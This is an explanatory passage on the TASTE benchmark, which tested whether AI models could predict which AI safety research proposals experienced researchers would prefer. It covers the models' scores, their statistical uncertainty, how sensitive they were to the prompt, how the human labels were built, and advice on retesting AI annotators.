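*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of 92 pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out later and were among the best models on general tests, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that the researchers themselves would have scored about 77%.

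The evidence that the newer models were worse is weak, because each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Fable 5's score of 60%, the highest of the 19 models, could also be luck. If each model had its own consistent preferences, unrelated to the researchers', the highest score would typically be about 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests some real ability. It is safer to conclude that the newer models' general improvements had not brought them close to expert judgment on this task.

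Small changes to the prompt also affected the models' judgments. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A project should therefore retest its AI annotator after changing the prompt, even if the model is the same.

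Baig and colleagues also had to work hard to get usable human labels. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Each researcher then discussed the proposals with a partner and revised their scores. The preferences they held with strong confidence after this matched those of people outside the discussion 68% of the time. All 92 pairs in the final benchmark had a clear difference in score, so it covers the easier choices, and a model that did well on it might still be unreliable on closer ones. In comments on *TASTE*, readers objected that the models could not discuss the proposals or search the web, so the comparison may underestimate the models' abilities.

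A team that changes only its model or prompt can test the new version cheaply on human labels it already has. A new task or codebook needs new human labels. A team that tries many models on the same labels should then test the best one on fresh labels.
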